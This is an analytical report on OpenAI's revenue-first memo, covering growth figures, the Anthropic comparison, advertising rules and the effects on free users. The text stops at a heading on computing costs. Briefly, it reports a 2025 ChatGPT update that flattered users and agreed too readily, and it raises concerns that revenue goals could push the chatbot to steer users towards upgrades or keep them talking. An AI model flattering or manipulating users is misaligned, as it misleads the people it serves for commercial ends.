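Several sceptics think that OpenAI's losses may outlast its funding. In January the journalist Sebastian Mallaby predicted in the New York Times that OpenAI would run out of money within about 18 months. He argued that Google and Microsoft can fund AI from older, profitable businesses until it makes money, while OpenAI depends on investors, though he did not doubt the technology itself. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, but *What Happens If OpenAI Dies?* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reported that Zitron made a similar argument in August. On this view cash is the figure to watch, because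 a company fails when it can no longer pay its bills, however fast its sales are growing.

To sceptics, the memo's instruction to bring in more revenue soon looks like a response to missed targets by a company that needs a better growth figure before its accounts become public. For years OpenAI could answer questions about its losses by pointing to its growth. Landymore, writing on 4 December about the reported shortfall, not the memo, argued that the company could no longer do so after a quarter with an operating loss of $13.5 billion. Investors were already reluctant to complete its latest funding round. The sceptics would say that a management confident in its finances could have told staff to raise gross profit or reduce cash burn.

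### The case for putting the mission first

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in December 2015. In the announcement, which Brockman signed with the researcher Ilya Sutskever, they said they wanted to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They wrote that without financial obligations, OpenAI could focus better on having a positive effect on people.

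Mission-first critics still accept the reasoning that researchers do better work for the public when they don't need to earn a return. They argue that a strong need to earn one will therefore distort the work. They see few obligations stronger than an instruction to put revenue first, given to all staff by the executive who controls products and sales.

Most of these critics accept that OpenAI needs money. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm to raise some, capped what the first investors could earn, and advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Money was clearly a means to the mission under that arrangement. They object that making revenue the main measure turns it into the goal. Staff may believe in the mission as sincerely as before and still settle hundreds of small questions by choosing whatever sells more.

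Suppose a team has a model ready for a large customer and a safety researcher asks for two more weeks of tests. If the team's goal is public benefit, it discusses how likely the tests are to find something dangerous, but if its goal is revenue, it starts with the cost of the delay. The team can calculate that cost to the dollar, while the researcher can only guess at a harm that may never happen, so the team may skip the tests even if nobody on it is greedy.

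When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. He had co-led the superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the compute the company had secured when it made the promise. Critics conclude that safety research could lose out even before revenue was the official goal, and they expect it to do worse when managers rank projects by what they will earn.

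Zoë Hitzig, an economist and researcher at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026, when the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In the New York Times, she wrote that people had told the chatbot about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no hidden agenda. She did not call advertising immoral, and she expected the first advertisements to follow the rules OpenAI had announced, but she worried that later ones would not. She argued that a company that depends on advertising income has a strong incentive to override its own rules. The same reasoning applies to any paying customers whose wishes conflict with the interests of people who use the product for free.

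Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, made a related argument in the same newspaper in October 2025, after the company announced that it would allow erotica for adults. He thought OpenAI should publish evidence that it had dealt with the mental health risks rather than expect the public to take its word. Commercial pressure makes such evidence more important, because a company that earns money by relaxing a restriction is a poor judge of whether the restriction is still needed.

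Other critics have focused on who controls the company. In April 2025 Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, helped organise *Not for Private Gain*, an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Other former employees and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton also signed it. The signatories asked the attorneys general to stop OpenAI from removing its nonprofit's control, arguing that the law then required the company to put its charitable purpose ahead of profit. OpenAI left the nonprofit in control, but the signatories' principle that somebody must have both the duty and the power to choose the mission when it conflicts with making money also applies to a revenue goal.

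Employees can sometimes exercise that power informally. In *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, Lovely (2026) described staff making Brockman retreat in a dispute that was not about revenue. Mission-first critics would not want to rely on this, because an employee who resists a revenue goal has to argue against the measure that colleagues and managers use to judge everyone's work, including the employee's own.

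### Five points of disagreement

The dispute over whether growth has stalled is mainly between management and the financial sceptics. OpenAI cites business sales that doubled in a quarter, while the sceptics cite total sales that barely moved in two months. If sales pick up with the next model, the memo will look like a sensible change of emphasis, but if customers have stopped increasing their spending, it will look more like an attempt to improve the accounts before the listing. The answer matters less to mission-first critics, but by their own reasoning they should worry more if OpenAI is missing its targets, because it would then have more reason to relax its rules.

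They care more about where additional revenue would come from. Contracts with hospitals would fit Brockman's claim that earning money and helping people go together. Relying heavily on advertising to free users would strengthen Hitzig's warning.

Sceptics mainly question whether more revenue can cover OpenAI's costs. Compute is profitable only if customers pay more for a machine's work than OpenAI pays for the machine, its electricity and a share of the research behind the models. A company with more demand than it can meet can still lose money on each customer, so Brockman's argument that demand will always exceed supply doesn't show that compute will be profitable.

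All three groups also have reason to ask whether revenue targets and a stock market listing lead a company to plan less far ahead. Brockman defends the six-month rule by pointing to how fast the technology is moving. A sceptic may fear that staff will bring sales forward at the expense of later profit. Mission-first critics expect the most damage to work that earns nothing directly, such as research on controlling future models.

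The last disagreement is about whether OpenAI's safeguards for its mission will work when they cost the company money. Management treats the mission as fixed and expects staff to resist pressures that threaten it. The critics ask who can refuse profitable business to protect the mission, and whether anyone at OpenAI has done so.

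## Whether OpenAI's growth has stalled

OpenAI's recognised revenue, the amount it earned in a period under accounting rules, was almost 50% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Over the next two months its annualised revenue, or run rate, barely moved. Run rate is a different measure, which only scales up a recent sales pace to a full year.

### The revenue record

None of OpenAI's revenue figures comes from published accounts. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that 2025 revenue comfortably beat an internal target of $10 billion.

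OpenAI's revenue grew 18% between the first and second quarters of 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Chinese in CBINEWS's *OpenAI二季度营收增长18%，但亏损加剧* (2026). Some shareholders were disappointed because they had expected OpenAI to catch up with Anthropic faster. The company told them that growth had picked up since it released several new models in July, and third-quarter revenue supported this. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, attributes the increase to the new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on AI agents.

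The figures for OpenAI's annualised revenue come from three articles. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) relays Bloomberg's figure for August. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives the figure that investors heard for the end of September. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's figure for the end of November.

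| Period or date | Recognised revenue | Annualised revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full year 2025 | about $13bn | – | Financial Times, via Stan |
| End of 2025 | – | about $20bn (half the August figure) | Bloomberg, via PYMNTS |
| First quarter 2026 | $5.7bn | – | Wall Street Journal, via CBINEWS |
| Second quarter 2026 | $6.7bn | – | Wall Street Journal, via CBINEWS |
| Mid-August 2026 | – | above $40bn | Bloomberg, via PYMNTS |
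| Third quarter 2026 | about $10bn | – | Bloomberg, in The Straits Times |
| End of September 2026 | – | about $50bn | OpenAI to investors, via Dina |
| End of November 2026 | – | about $50bn | Wall Street Journal, via Forlini |

### How $10 billion and $50 billion can both be true

OpenAI's annualised revenue of $50 billion at the end of the quarter was more than four times the quarter's $10 billion because revenue grew during the quarter. For illustration, if OpenAI had earned $2.7 billion in July, $3.3 billion in August and $4 billion in September, the total would be $10 billion, but September's revenue multiplied by twelve would be $48 billion. The annualised figure based on the last day of September would be higher still.

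OpenAI's real figures fit this pattern. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company told investors its annualised revenue rose 77% during the third quarter. A 77% rise to $50 billion means it started the quarter at about $28 billion. If it climbed steadily, it averaged $39 billion, which would bring in a little under $10 billion over three months. The figures are consistent with each other, but that doesn't prove them right, because OpenAI supplied them all.

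The two measures can differ much more over a full year. According to documents Bloomberg saw, Anthropic's actual revenue for 2025 was about $4.6 billion, while it was announcing annualised revenue of more than $9 billion. *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*, 董's Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting from October, adds that OpenAI then expected to end 2026 with annualised revenue of at least $70 billion but actual revenue of only about $35 billion for the year. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, compared the fixation on annualised revenue to studying a kindergarten pupil's report card. He thought investors should ask how much these companies must eventually sell to cover their spending and justify valuations above $1 trillion.

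### How OpenAI builds the annualised figure

OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates annualised revenue. Forlini notes that companies may base the figure on revenue from a quarter, a month or even a single day. Landymore says OpenAI's figure combines current subscription income with projected usage.

Subscription revenue is fairly easy to project, because a person who pays $20 a month will bring in $240 over a year unless she cancels. Usage revenue is harder to project, because a business that pays for each task can spend heavily one month and very little the next. Suppose a software firm spends $1 million in September on having OpenAI's models rewrite an old program, then $200,000 in October on routine work. Multiplying each month's spending by 12 gives annual revenue of $12 million based on September and $2.4 million based on October, though the firm may be happy with the product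 throughout.

Big temporary projects may therefore have inflated the September figure, making the next two months look worse than they were. Usage contributed to the third quarter's growth. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) cites a report by The Information that demand for recent models, including image models, had raised revenue from OpenAI's API, which software firms use to build its models into their own products. Nobody has reported how much of the $50 billion comes from usage, so the size of any distortion is unknown.

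Price cuts also affect the usage part quickly. If OpenAI lowers a price by 20% and customers use 25% more, revenue stays the same. By August, OpenAI had cut the prices of its two latest models, according to CBINEWS, because business customers were becoming more careful about spending on AI and moving work to cheaper Chinese systems. Flat revenue after a price cut could mean that customers are using OpenAI's models considerably more, though investors would still want to know when the extra use will increase revenue.

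### The October correction

*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 29 September, reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue, another name for annualised revenue, was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, the Financial Times reported that annualised revenue was close to $50 billion at the end of September, citing documents OpenAI had shared with its backers.

The $20 billion difference comes from two ways of counting revenue, not from a fall in sales. A person familiar with the matter told CNBC that the earlier figure, which CNBC reported as $68 billion, was gross revenue, including money that customers paid to OpenAI's partners and that the partners kept. The person said that using gross revenue was meant to make OpenAI easier to compare with Anthropic. The $50 billion figure was net revenue, which counted only OpenAI's own share.

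Accounts differ on who was responsible for the confusion. The headline of Mills (2026), *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, treats the lower figure as a correction to press reports. The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) attributes the earlier $70 billion figure to OpenAI itself. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, also writes that the company had given investors the higher figure about a month before. If OpenAI did give investors a gross number without labelling it clearly, investors had a fair complaint, even though the revenue was real.

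The explanation is plausible but hard to check. For it to be true, partners would have to keep about $18 billion a year of what customers pay for OpenAI's technology, and no one has published a breakdown. It is also unclear who the partners are. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*, an AFP report, gives the chipmaker Nvidia as an example, while 董 names Microsoft. Microsoft seems likelier to account for most of the difference, since it sells OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers.

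On the day of the Financial Times report, the Nasdaq fell 1.25%, its largest one-day fall since mid-August. CoreWeave, which rents out computing for AI, fell 8%, and Oracle, which has very large contracts with OpenAI, fell 5.5%. Wheatley notes that the Nasdaq had opened lower and that the report made the fall steeper, so OpenAI accounts for only part of the day's loss. Still, investors took the correction as news about demand for AI, and they had few other figures to go on. Mark Luschini, chief investment strategist at the financial firm Janney Montgomery Scott, told Bloomberg that investing becomes very difficult when such an important company is partly a black box.

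### The comparison with Anthropic

Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion in its 2 November securities filing, ahead of its IPO. This figure is more reliable than OpenAI's $10 billion because a company can face legal penalties for misstating its results in such a filing. Anthropic's figures for the first two quarters come from a press article, 赵's *二季度收入仅增18%！OpenAI“暴雷”，远低于Anthropic*.

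| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7bn | $4.73bn |
| Second | $6.7bn | above $11.5bn |
| Third | about $10bn | $16.96bn |

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the second quarter, but in the third OpenAI grew by nearly 50% and Anthropic by about 47%. OpenAI had stopped falling behind in percentage terms, and on that basis Bloomberg judged in November that it had regained momentum. The gap in dollars still widened, from nearly $5 billion to about $7 billion.

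The comparison is flawed, however, because the companies count sales through cloud partners differently. Suppose a bank pays Amazon $100 to use an AI model, and Amazon keeps $20 and passes on $80. Anthropic treats Amazon as a sales channel and records the full $100. OpenAI, selling through Microsoft on similar terms, would record $80. Damodaran considers either method acceptable if a company applies it consistently and explains it clearly. 董 reports that investors who tried to put both companies on the same basis concluded that they didn't have enough information to do it accurately.

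Rough estimates, however, all put Anthropic ahead. Partners would have to keep about 41 cents of every dollar of revenue Anthropic reports for its net revenue to be as low as OpenAI's. A September headline on 华尔街见闻, the Chinese financial news site that published 董's article, put the partners' share at 16 cents. Even if partners took that share of all Anthropic's revenue, including its direct sales, Anthropic would have about $14 billion left for the third quarter.

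The estimate can also start from OpenAI's figures. Its gross annualised revenue of $68 billion was 36% higher than its net figure, and adding 36% to its third-quarter revenue gives $13.6 billion, well short of Anthropic's $17 billion. The accounting difference therefore explains perhaps half of Anthropic's apparent lead, but not all of it.

### The report of 3 December

The Wall Street Journal reported on 3 December that OpenAI had ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook. That implies an outlook of about $62 billion.

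Only one of the Journal's anonymous sources gave the size of the shortfall, according to a Korean summary, *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026). But the 20% figure is consistent with what OpenAI was telling people in October. If annualised revenue grew at a constant rate from $50 billion at the end of September to $70 billion at the end of December, it would reach $62.6 billion at the end of November. The missed target was therefore probably an interim step towards the $70 billion that OpenAI had forecast for the end of the year. To reach $70 billion from November's $50 billion, revenue would have to grow 40% in December alone. Brockman told staff that it rose by a little over 20% in July, when growth was unusually fast.

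The Journal's sources mainly blamed the reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model. Several early testers said publicly that they disliked it. One wrote that he "genuinely hated" aspects of it and would not recommend it over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, though he was very impressed by its ability to operate a computer. These remarks are weak evidence of what customers in general think. But programmers' opinions matter a great deal to OpenAI, because businesses that pay by usage can easily send their coding work to a rival.

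GPT-6.2 may have mattered less to individual subscribers, most of whom probably never compare coding models. The Journal's sources said that neither individuals nor businesses had increased their spending as much as OpenAI expected. Competition has grown too. Forlini mentions Google's Neon model, which has been taking market share, and Amazon's Ergo. But Neon came out in the second half of November and Ergo in December, so neither can have caused a weak October.

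OpenAI replied that its enterprise annualised revenue had doubled. This agrees with the 107% increase it gave investors in October, but that figure was for the third quarter, which ended on 30 September, just before the flat period began. In the statements that Forlini and Landymore quote, OpenAI did not dispute the Journal's figures or give its own for October or November. Its remarks about advertising and cybersecurity concerned possible sources of future growth.

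### Whether "stalled" is the right word

The evidence for a stall consists of two rounded numbers, "about $50 billion" in both September and November. The actual figure could have risen from $48 billion to $52 billion, which is 8% in two months, or about 60% a year if that rate continued. It could equally have fallen from $52 billion to $48 billion.

The figures show that growth slowed sharply. To rise 77% in the third quarter, annualised revenue had to grow by about 21% a month, and growth in October and November was far below that, even allowing for rounding. Some slowing was inevitable, because a company growing 21% a month becomes almost ten times as large in a year. A fairer test is whether OpenAI is still on course to double annually. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter post from the research group Epoch AI, notes that very few technology companies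 with more than $1 billion in revenue grow by over 100% a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have reached about $56 billion by the end of November. It seems to have missed both that figure and its own much higher target.

OpenAI's recent history gives some support to the idea of a pause. Its annualised revenue rose from about $20 billion to $28 billion in the first half of 2026, or roughly 6% a month, then jumped after the July models. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* described the third quarter as a rebound from slower growth. A prediction in June that OpenAI's best growth was over would have been wrong within weeks. Even if annualised revenue ended December at $50 billion, it would be two and a half times its level a year earlier.

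But revenue still grew during the slow first half, whereas this time it went flat even though OpenAI had a new model to sell. If sales slow before a new model arrives, a company can reasonably expect them to recover when it does, but if the new model disappoints customers, recovery depends on the next one being better. 박 reports that OpenAI is preparing a new family of models for markets such as cybersecurity, and their effect on sales should help show whether growth has stalled.

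There are also reasons to expect a longer slowdown. ChatGPT's user growth had already weakened by the summer, and the cheaper Chinese systems that drew customers away then are still available. The third quarter's surge may have included many businesses trying AI agents for the first time. If most businesses keen to try agents have now done so, further growth depends on persuading them to use agents for more of their work, which may take longer than signing them up.

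OpenAI's next quarterly result could mislead people about whether its growth has stalled. If annualised revenue stays at $50 billion throughout the fourth quarter, revenue for the quarter will be about $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third. The press could then report strong growth even though sales had not risen since September. Revenue for 2026 would total $34.9 billion, almost exactly the $35 billion that OpenAI expected in October, so even meeting that forecast would not show that growth had resumed. The first quarter of 2027 will be a better test, because at a constant $50 billion a year, revenue would again be about $12.5 billion, with no growth over the previous quarter.

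The most useful figure would be how much customers who were already paying at the end of September have spent in each month since. Investors in software companies commonly ask for a version of this, called net revenue retention. If it is 100%, existing customers together spend as much as before, and a better model could persuade them to spend more, as happened in July. If it has dropped to 85%, OpenAI is reaching the same total revenue by replacing lost business from existing customers with new customers, which is much harder to keep up.

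To account for price cuts, OpenAI would need to show how much those customers use its models as well as how much they pay. Rising use at lower prices would mean demand is healthy and the weakness is in pricing. If use stayed flat for several months after a well-received new model, it would be hard to call the slowdown temporary.

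## Where more revenue could come from, and what it means for free users

OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $50 billion works out to roughly $42 for each of its 1.2 billion weekly users. Most of that money comes from businesses, so the average consumer brings in much less.

OpenAI's growth figures allow a rough estimate of how much less. It told investors in October that total annualised revenue had risen 77% in the third quarter and the business part 107%. The more slowly consumer revenue grew that quarter, the larger the business part must have been for the total to rise 77%.

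| If consumer revenue grew in the quarter by | Business revenue at end of September | Consumer revenue | Consumer revenue per weekly user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | about $42bn | about $8bn | about $7 a year |
| 25% | about $37bn | about $13bn | about $11 a year |
| 50% | about $28bn | about $22bn | about $19 a year |

These estimates assume that both percentages cover the same dates and that all non-business revenue comes from consumers. In the bottom row, business revenue starts the quarter slightly behind consumer revenue and ends it ahead. That would fit Sarah Friar's remark to investors in August that enterprise was now bigger, although she didn't say when that changed.

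The number of users has grown unevenly. 문 (2026), in *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*, reported that ChatGPT reached a billion users at the end of July, seven months after OpenAI's internal deadline, and blamed competition from Google and Anthropic for the delay. At its developer event on 29 September, OpenAI claimed 1.2 billion weekly users across all its products. In early December it gave the same figure for ChatGPT alone. Brockman may have dropped the weekly user count as a measure just after it stopped rising quickly, although rounding could hide tens of millions of new users.

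### Subscriptions

The number of subscribers has grown faster than the number of users. OpenAI announced at a press briefing on 2 December that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying subscribers, up from the 50 million it reported in February. Faisal (2026) points out in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that the two figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier one covered only consumers and the new one includes business plans. OpenAI has not disclosed how many of the 100 million are on business plans.

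DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* reports that OpenAI also had more than 9 million paying business users in February. A fairer comparison is therefore between 59 million and 100 million paying users, an increase of about 70% in nine months. The paying share of weekly users rose from about 6.6% to 8.3%. This is good evidence that OpenAI can still turn users into customers, although some of the new subscribers are employees whose companies pay for them.

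The prices subscribers pay matter as much as the number of subscribers. In January 2026 OpenAI introduced Go, an $8-a-month plan, in the United States. Plus, the standard plan, had launched at $20 a month. To close the gap of about $12 billion between November's annualised revenue and its internal outlook, OpenAI would need 50 million more subscribers at $20 or 125 million more at $8. Cheap plans can also reduce revenue, because a Plus subscriber who moves to Go still counts as one paying user but brings in $144 less a year.

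OpenAI can also raise subscription revenue by reserving its best new features for paying users. The latest example is Dots, an AI agent that keeps running in the background. According to Eastmoney's *ChatGPT付费用户突破1亿 OpenAI新智能体Dots扩大服务范围* (2026), OpenAI first offered Dots to Pro subscribers and some business customers, then extended it to more paying users on 2 December. Such an agent could be a better reason to subscribe than a smarter chatbot, because people who use ChatGPT for quick questions may never reach the free version's limits.

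Brockman expects ChatGPT to help people discover such features. He told Stratechery in September that an AI that understands what someone is trying to do can suggest a better way to do it, such as by connecting another of their accounts. OpenAI could use the same method to sell subscriptions. Suggesting an upgrade during a task would probably persuade more people than a banner, but users would have to wonder whether ChatGPT was recommending the paid feature because they needed it.

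### Advertising

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, showing them to adults in the United States who used the free version or the Go plan. It placed them below the chatbot's answers and labelled them as sponsored. It matched advertisements to the topic of the conversation, so someone asking for recipes might see an offer from a grocery delivery service. It could also use the person's past chats and earlier responses to advertisements.

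Press reports in August put annualised advertising revenue at about $1 billion, and OpenAI's spokesperson gave no newer figure in December. A billion dollars is only 2% of OpenAI's current annualised revenue, and about a dollar a year for each free ChatGPT user.

Advertising revenue has a lot of room to grow. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earned about $160 billion from advertising in 2024, or some $48 for each of its daily users. If OpenAI earned $5 a year from each of its 1.1 billion non-paying users, advertising would bring in $5.5 billion a year. ChatGPT has one advantage over a social network because people often tell it exactly what they want to buy. But they also use it for homework and rewriting emails, when there may be nothing to sell them.

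Most of the advertising revenue could come from Americans. Brockman estimated that perhaps a third of them use ChatGPT every week, which would be about 115 million people, or a tenth of its users. Advertisers generally pay far more to reach Americans than to reach people in poorer countries.

OpenAI published its advertising rules in January, before the test began:

- Advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI keeps the two separate and labels the advertisements clearly.
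- Advertisers do not see users' conversations, and OpenAI does not sell them users' data.
- Users can turn off personalisation and clear the data used for advertising.
- OpenAI does not show advertisements to people it believes are under 18, or beside sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics.
- There will always be a way to avoid advertisements, including a paid plan without them.
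- OpenAI does not optimise ChatGPT for the time people spend in it, and puts their trust and experience ahead of revenue.

The ban on advertising beside health questions could cost OpenAI a lot of revenue, because drug makers, insurers and clinics would pay well to reach the 300 million people who ask such questions each week. If OpenAI keeps the ban as its need for revenue grows, that will be fairly strong evidence that it takes its advertising rules seriously.

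Outsiders can check some of the rules more easily than others. Anyone can see whether an advertisement has a label. To find out whether advertising affects the answers, a researcher could ask the same shopping questions from many free and Plus accounts and compare how often ChatGPT recommends companies that advertise. That test would miss any influence built into the model that both groups use. Checking how OpenAI uses people's data would require access to its systems, so users mostly have to trust the company.

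### Business customers and developers

문 reported that OpenAI had more than 2 million business customers at the end of July. If they produced between $28 billion and $42 billion of annualised revenue two months later, the average was between $14,000 and $21,000 each. A few very large contracts probably raise that average well above what a typical small firm pays.

Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, can increase both subscription and usage revenue, because programmers may start on a subscription and then give it longer jobs that use more compute. OpenAI has also begun to let some major customers pay only when the AI completes a task, such as resolving a customer support request, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. Suppose a retailer agrees to pay $1 for each request the AI resolves, and it resolves 70 out of 100. OpenAI earns $70, though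 it has used compute on all 100. If a better model resolves 85, OpenAI earns 21% more from the same retailer.

This kind of pricing fits Brockman's view that businesses will pay for more intelligent models, since OpenAI earns more only if the model gets better at the work. It also gives OpenAI more of the risk, because a weak model would reduce revenue immediately. OpenAI and its customers would have to agree on what counts as success; for example, a shopper who gives up and closes the chat should not count as a resolved request.

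Businesses could be willing to hand more tasks to AI agents as the agents get better at using computers. Until recently, an agent usually needed a separate connector for each program it used, and many older programs had none. Brockman told Stratechery that Astra can work through the screen, keyboard and mouse as a person does, which makes it "almost this universal connector". A hospital or insurer with twenty-year-old software could use an agent without replacing its systems. Brockman said companies would still need ways to supervise and track what the agents do. Cautious customers may wait for those before spending much.

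He also wants to stop treating consumers and businesses as separate markets. OpenAI is trying to build "one unified stack", a single system that people use at home and at work. This is one of the more encouraging parts of the plan for free users, because improvements that business customers pay for can reach them without separate development, although OpenAI would still decide when.

### Cybersecurity and drug development

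OpenAI sells cybersecurity products under a programme called Daybreak, which Forlini describes as a major focus. Companies have good reason to pay for AI that finds weaknesses in their software before criminals do, and they need the service again whenever the software changes. According to The Information, Brockman has personally pushed OpenAI towards cybersecurity.

OpenAI has not given a revenue figure for Daybreak, so Daybreak is better evidence of where management hopes to grow than of growth so far. The abilities that protect a company can also help someone attack it, so OpenAI may have to refuse some customers who are willing to pay. How far to restrict sales is part of OpenAI's internal dispute over safety.

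OpenAI could earn money from drug development by selling research tools to drug companies, which might produce revenue within months, or by taking a share of sales from medicines it helps to discover, which would probably take a decade or more. The published passages of the memo do not specify which OpenAI has in mind. $1 billion of drug revenue in ten years is worth about $160 million today at a discount rate of 20%, and less than $10 million at 59%. Sales of new medicines will not help OpenAI meet its targets before the listing.

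### Competition for those sales

Most of OpenAI's plausible growth is in markets where customers can buy from competitors. Anthropic already earns more, mainly from businesses. In December 2025, Menlo Ventures estimated in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* that Anthropic received 40% of what companies spent on access to AI models, compared with 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google. Menlo invests in Anthropic and its figures are a year old, so they are a weak guide to current shares, but Anthropic's later revenue growth suggests that Menlo ranked the companies correctly.

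More recent data come from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models. Forlini cites the data as showing that Google's Gemini 4 Neon was gaining market share within weeks of its release, but does not give a percentage. OpenRouter's customers may need only a few minutes to change models, while a bank that has spent six months approving a supplier will move more slowly. The data are therefore an early sign of what developers prefer, but they probably exaggerate how fast OpenAI is losing business overall.

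Price is a large part of Neon's appeal. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, found in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026) that Neon performed about as well as Anthropic's best models on coding, at roughly half the cost per task. OpenAI can cut its prices in response, as it did in the summer, but then it needs more usage to keep revenue level.

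Cheap open models, which companies can download and run themselves, create a different problem because customers can combine them with expensive ones. On Amazon's coding test, its open model Ergo passed 65% of tasks at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which passed 85%, as The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026). If a company sent every task to Ergo first and only the 35% that failed to Opus, it would pay about 45% of what it would cost to use Opus for everything. The saving depends on identifying failed tasks cheaply, which is often possible with code because programmers can run tests on it.

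A company that used this approach with OpenAI's models could stay a satisfied customer while spending less than half as much. OpenAI would keep the hardest work, which supports Brockman's decision to protect research on frontier models. It would lose much of the routine work, and nobody has published a good estimate of how OpenAI's business revenue divides between hard and routine work.

### What changes for people who do not pay

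OpenAI is unlikely to close or drastically shrink its free service soon, because Brockman has given an assurance, relayed by Neely, that the free and cheap plans will stay, and the company reportedly still wants more users. But neither the assurance nor the report covers how good the free service will be, or how long its users will wait for features that OpenAI builds first for paying customers.

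OpenAI has put subscribers first since at least March 2023, when it gave GPT-4 to paying ChatGPT users. Free users got a model of that class 14 months later, in May 2024. The wait was much shorter for deep research, a feature that writes long reports from many web pages. Subscribers to the most expensive plan got it in February 2025, and free users got a lighter version in April. OpenAI also restricted Dots to paying users before the memo. The memo could still lengthen these delays, and comparing release dates would show whether it does.

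Compute is the more serious constraint. Free users and paying companies may need the same machines, and when there aren't enough, a manager following the memo has a clear reason to serve the companies first.

A free user still has some value under the new measure because they might subscribe later. Between February and December, the number of paying users rose by about 41 million, or nearly 5% of the people who weren't paying in February. Suppose, for illustration, that a free user has a 4% chance of starting a subscription in a year's time. At a discount rate of 59%, the first year of that possible subscription is worth about $2.40 today on the $8 plan and $6 on the $20 plan. Both are more than the roughly $1 a year that a free user brings in through advertising. OpenAI therefore has a commercial reason to keep the free version good enough to attract future subscribers.

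That reason is much weaker for some people than for others. A student in a rich country may soon have a salary and an employer that buys software. A farmer in a poor country may never be able to afford a subscription, and advertisers will pay little to reach him, although he might benefit more from free advice than the student. If OpenAI needed to save compute and judged itself strictly by revenue, it would have reason to cut service to people like the farmer. It could do so without removing anyone's access, by lowering message limits or using a smaller model.

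The old measure gave free users some protection against this, because cutting the service until people left would have reduced the number OpenAI was trying to increase. The protection was never very strong, since someone who opened ChatGPT once a week counted in full even if the answers were poor. Competition also protects free users. Google can pay for a free chatbot with its search advertising revenue, and people who find ChatGPT too restricted can easily switch.

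Advertising lets free users bring in revenue in return for the compute they use. When OpenAI began testing advertisements, it let free users turn them off in exchange for fewer messages a day. A larger advertising business could pay for higher limits, especially in countries where few people subscribe. This is the best argument that advertising helps free users, but it depends on OpenAI spending some of the money on them even when paying customers want the same compute.

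### Advertising and people's attention

Advertising revenue depends on how many people see advertisements, how often they see them and what advertisers pay for each one. OpenAI can increase it by attracting more people or by keeping the same people in longer conversations. A revenue goal therefore makes free users' time more valuable to OpenAI than it was when the company mainly counted weekly users, because a person's second hour in ChatGPT doesn't change the weekly count but can include several more advertisements.

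Pursuing more users also carries risks. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered people and agreed with them too readily, explaining that it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback. ChatGPT had no advertisements then, so a company can make a chatbot too eager to please simply by trying to make people like it. Dropping weekly users as the main goal removes one reason to use flattery to bring people back, particularly for teams whose revenue comes from businesses.

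OpenAI gains nothing from longer conversations with fixed-price subscribers unless they make those subscribers more likely to renew. A subscriber who solves a problem in five minutes may be just as willing to keep paying as one who chats for an hour. The new measure therefore seems most likely to encourage excessive use among people who see advertisements, most of whom pay nothing.

OpenAI addresses this worry in its advertising rules, where it promises not to optimise for time spent and to put trust ahead of revenue. The second promise is hard to reconcile with a memo that calls revenue the most important business metric, unless OpenAI treats the rules as limits that no revenue estimate can override. Brockman may well intend that. But a team can obey the rule against optimising for time spent and still choose the version of a feature that brings in the most advertising revenue. If that version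 earns more because it keeps people talking, the effect is much the same as optimising for time spent.

For now, OpenAI has little to gain from breaking its advertising rules. Doubling advertising revenue from its August level would add about 2% to the company's total, while a scandal could drive away subscribers and business customers who bring in far more. OpenAI would have more to gain if advertising grew to a fifth of revenue, and Zoë Hitzig's warning was about later advertisements rather than the first ones. Pressure to raise revenue could also lead to more advertising without any broken promise. The rules guarantee that at least one paid plan will have no advertisements, but they do not specify which, so OpenAI could put advertisements in the $20 plan and keep them out of only a more expensive one.

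## Whether more revenue can cover the cost of computing

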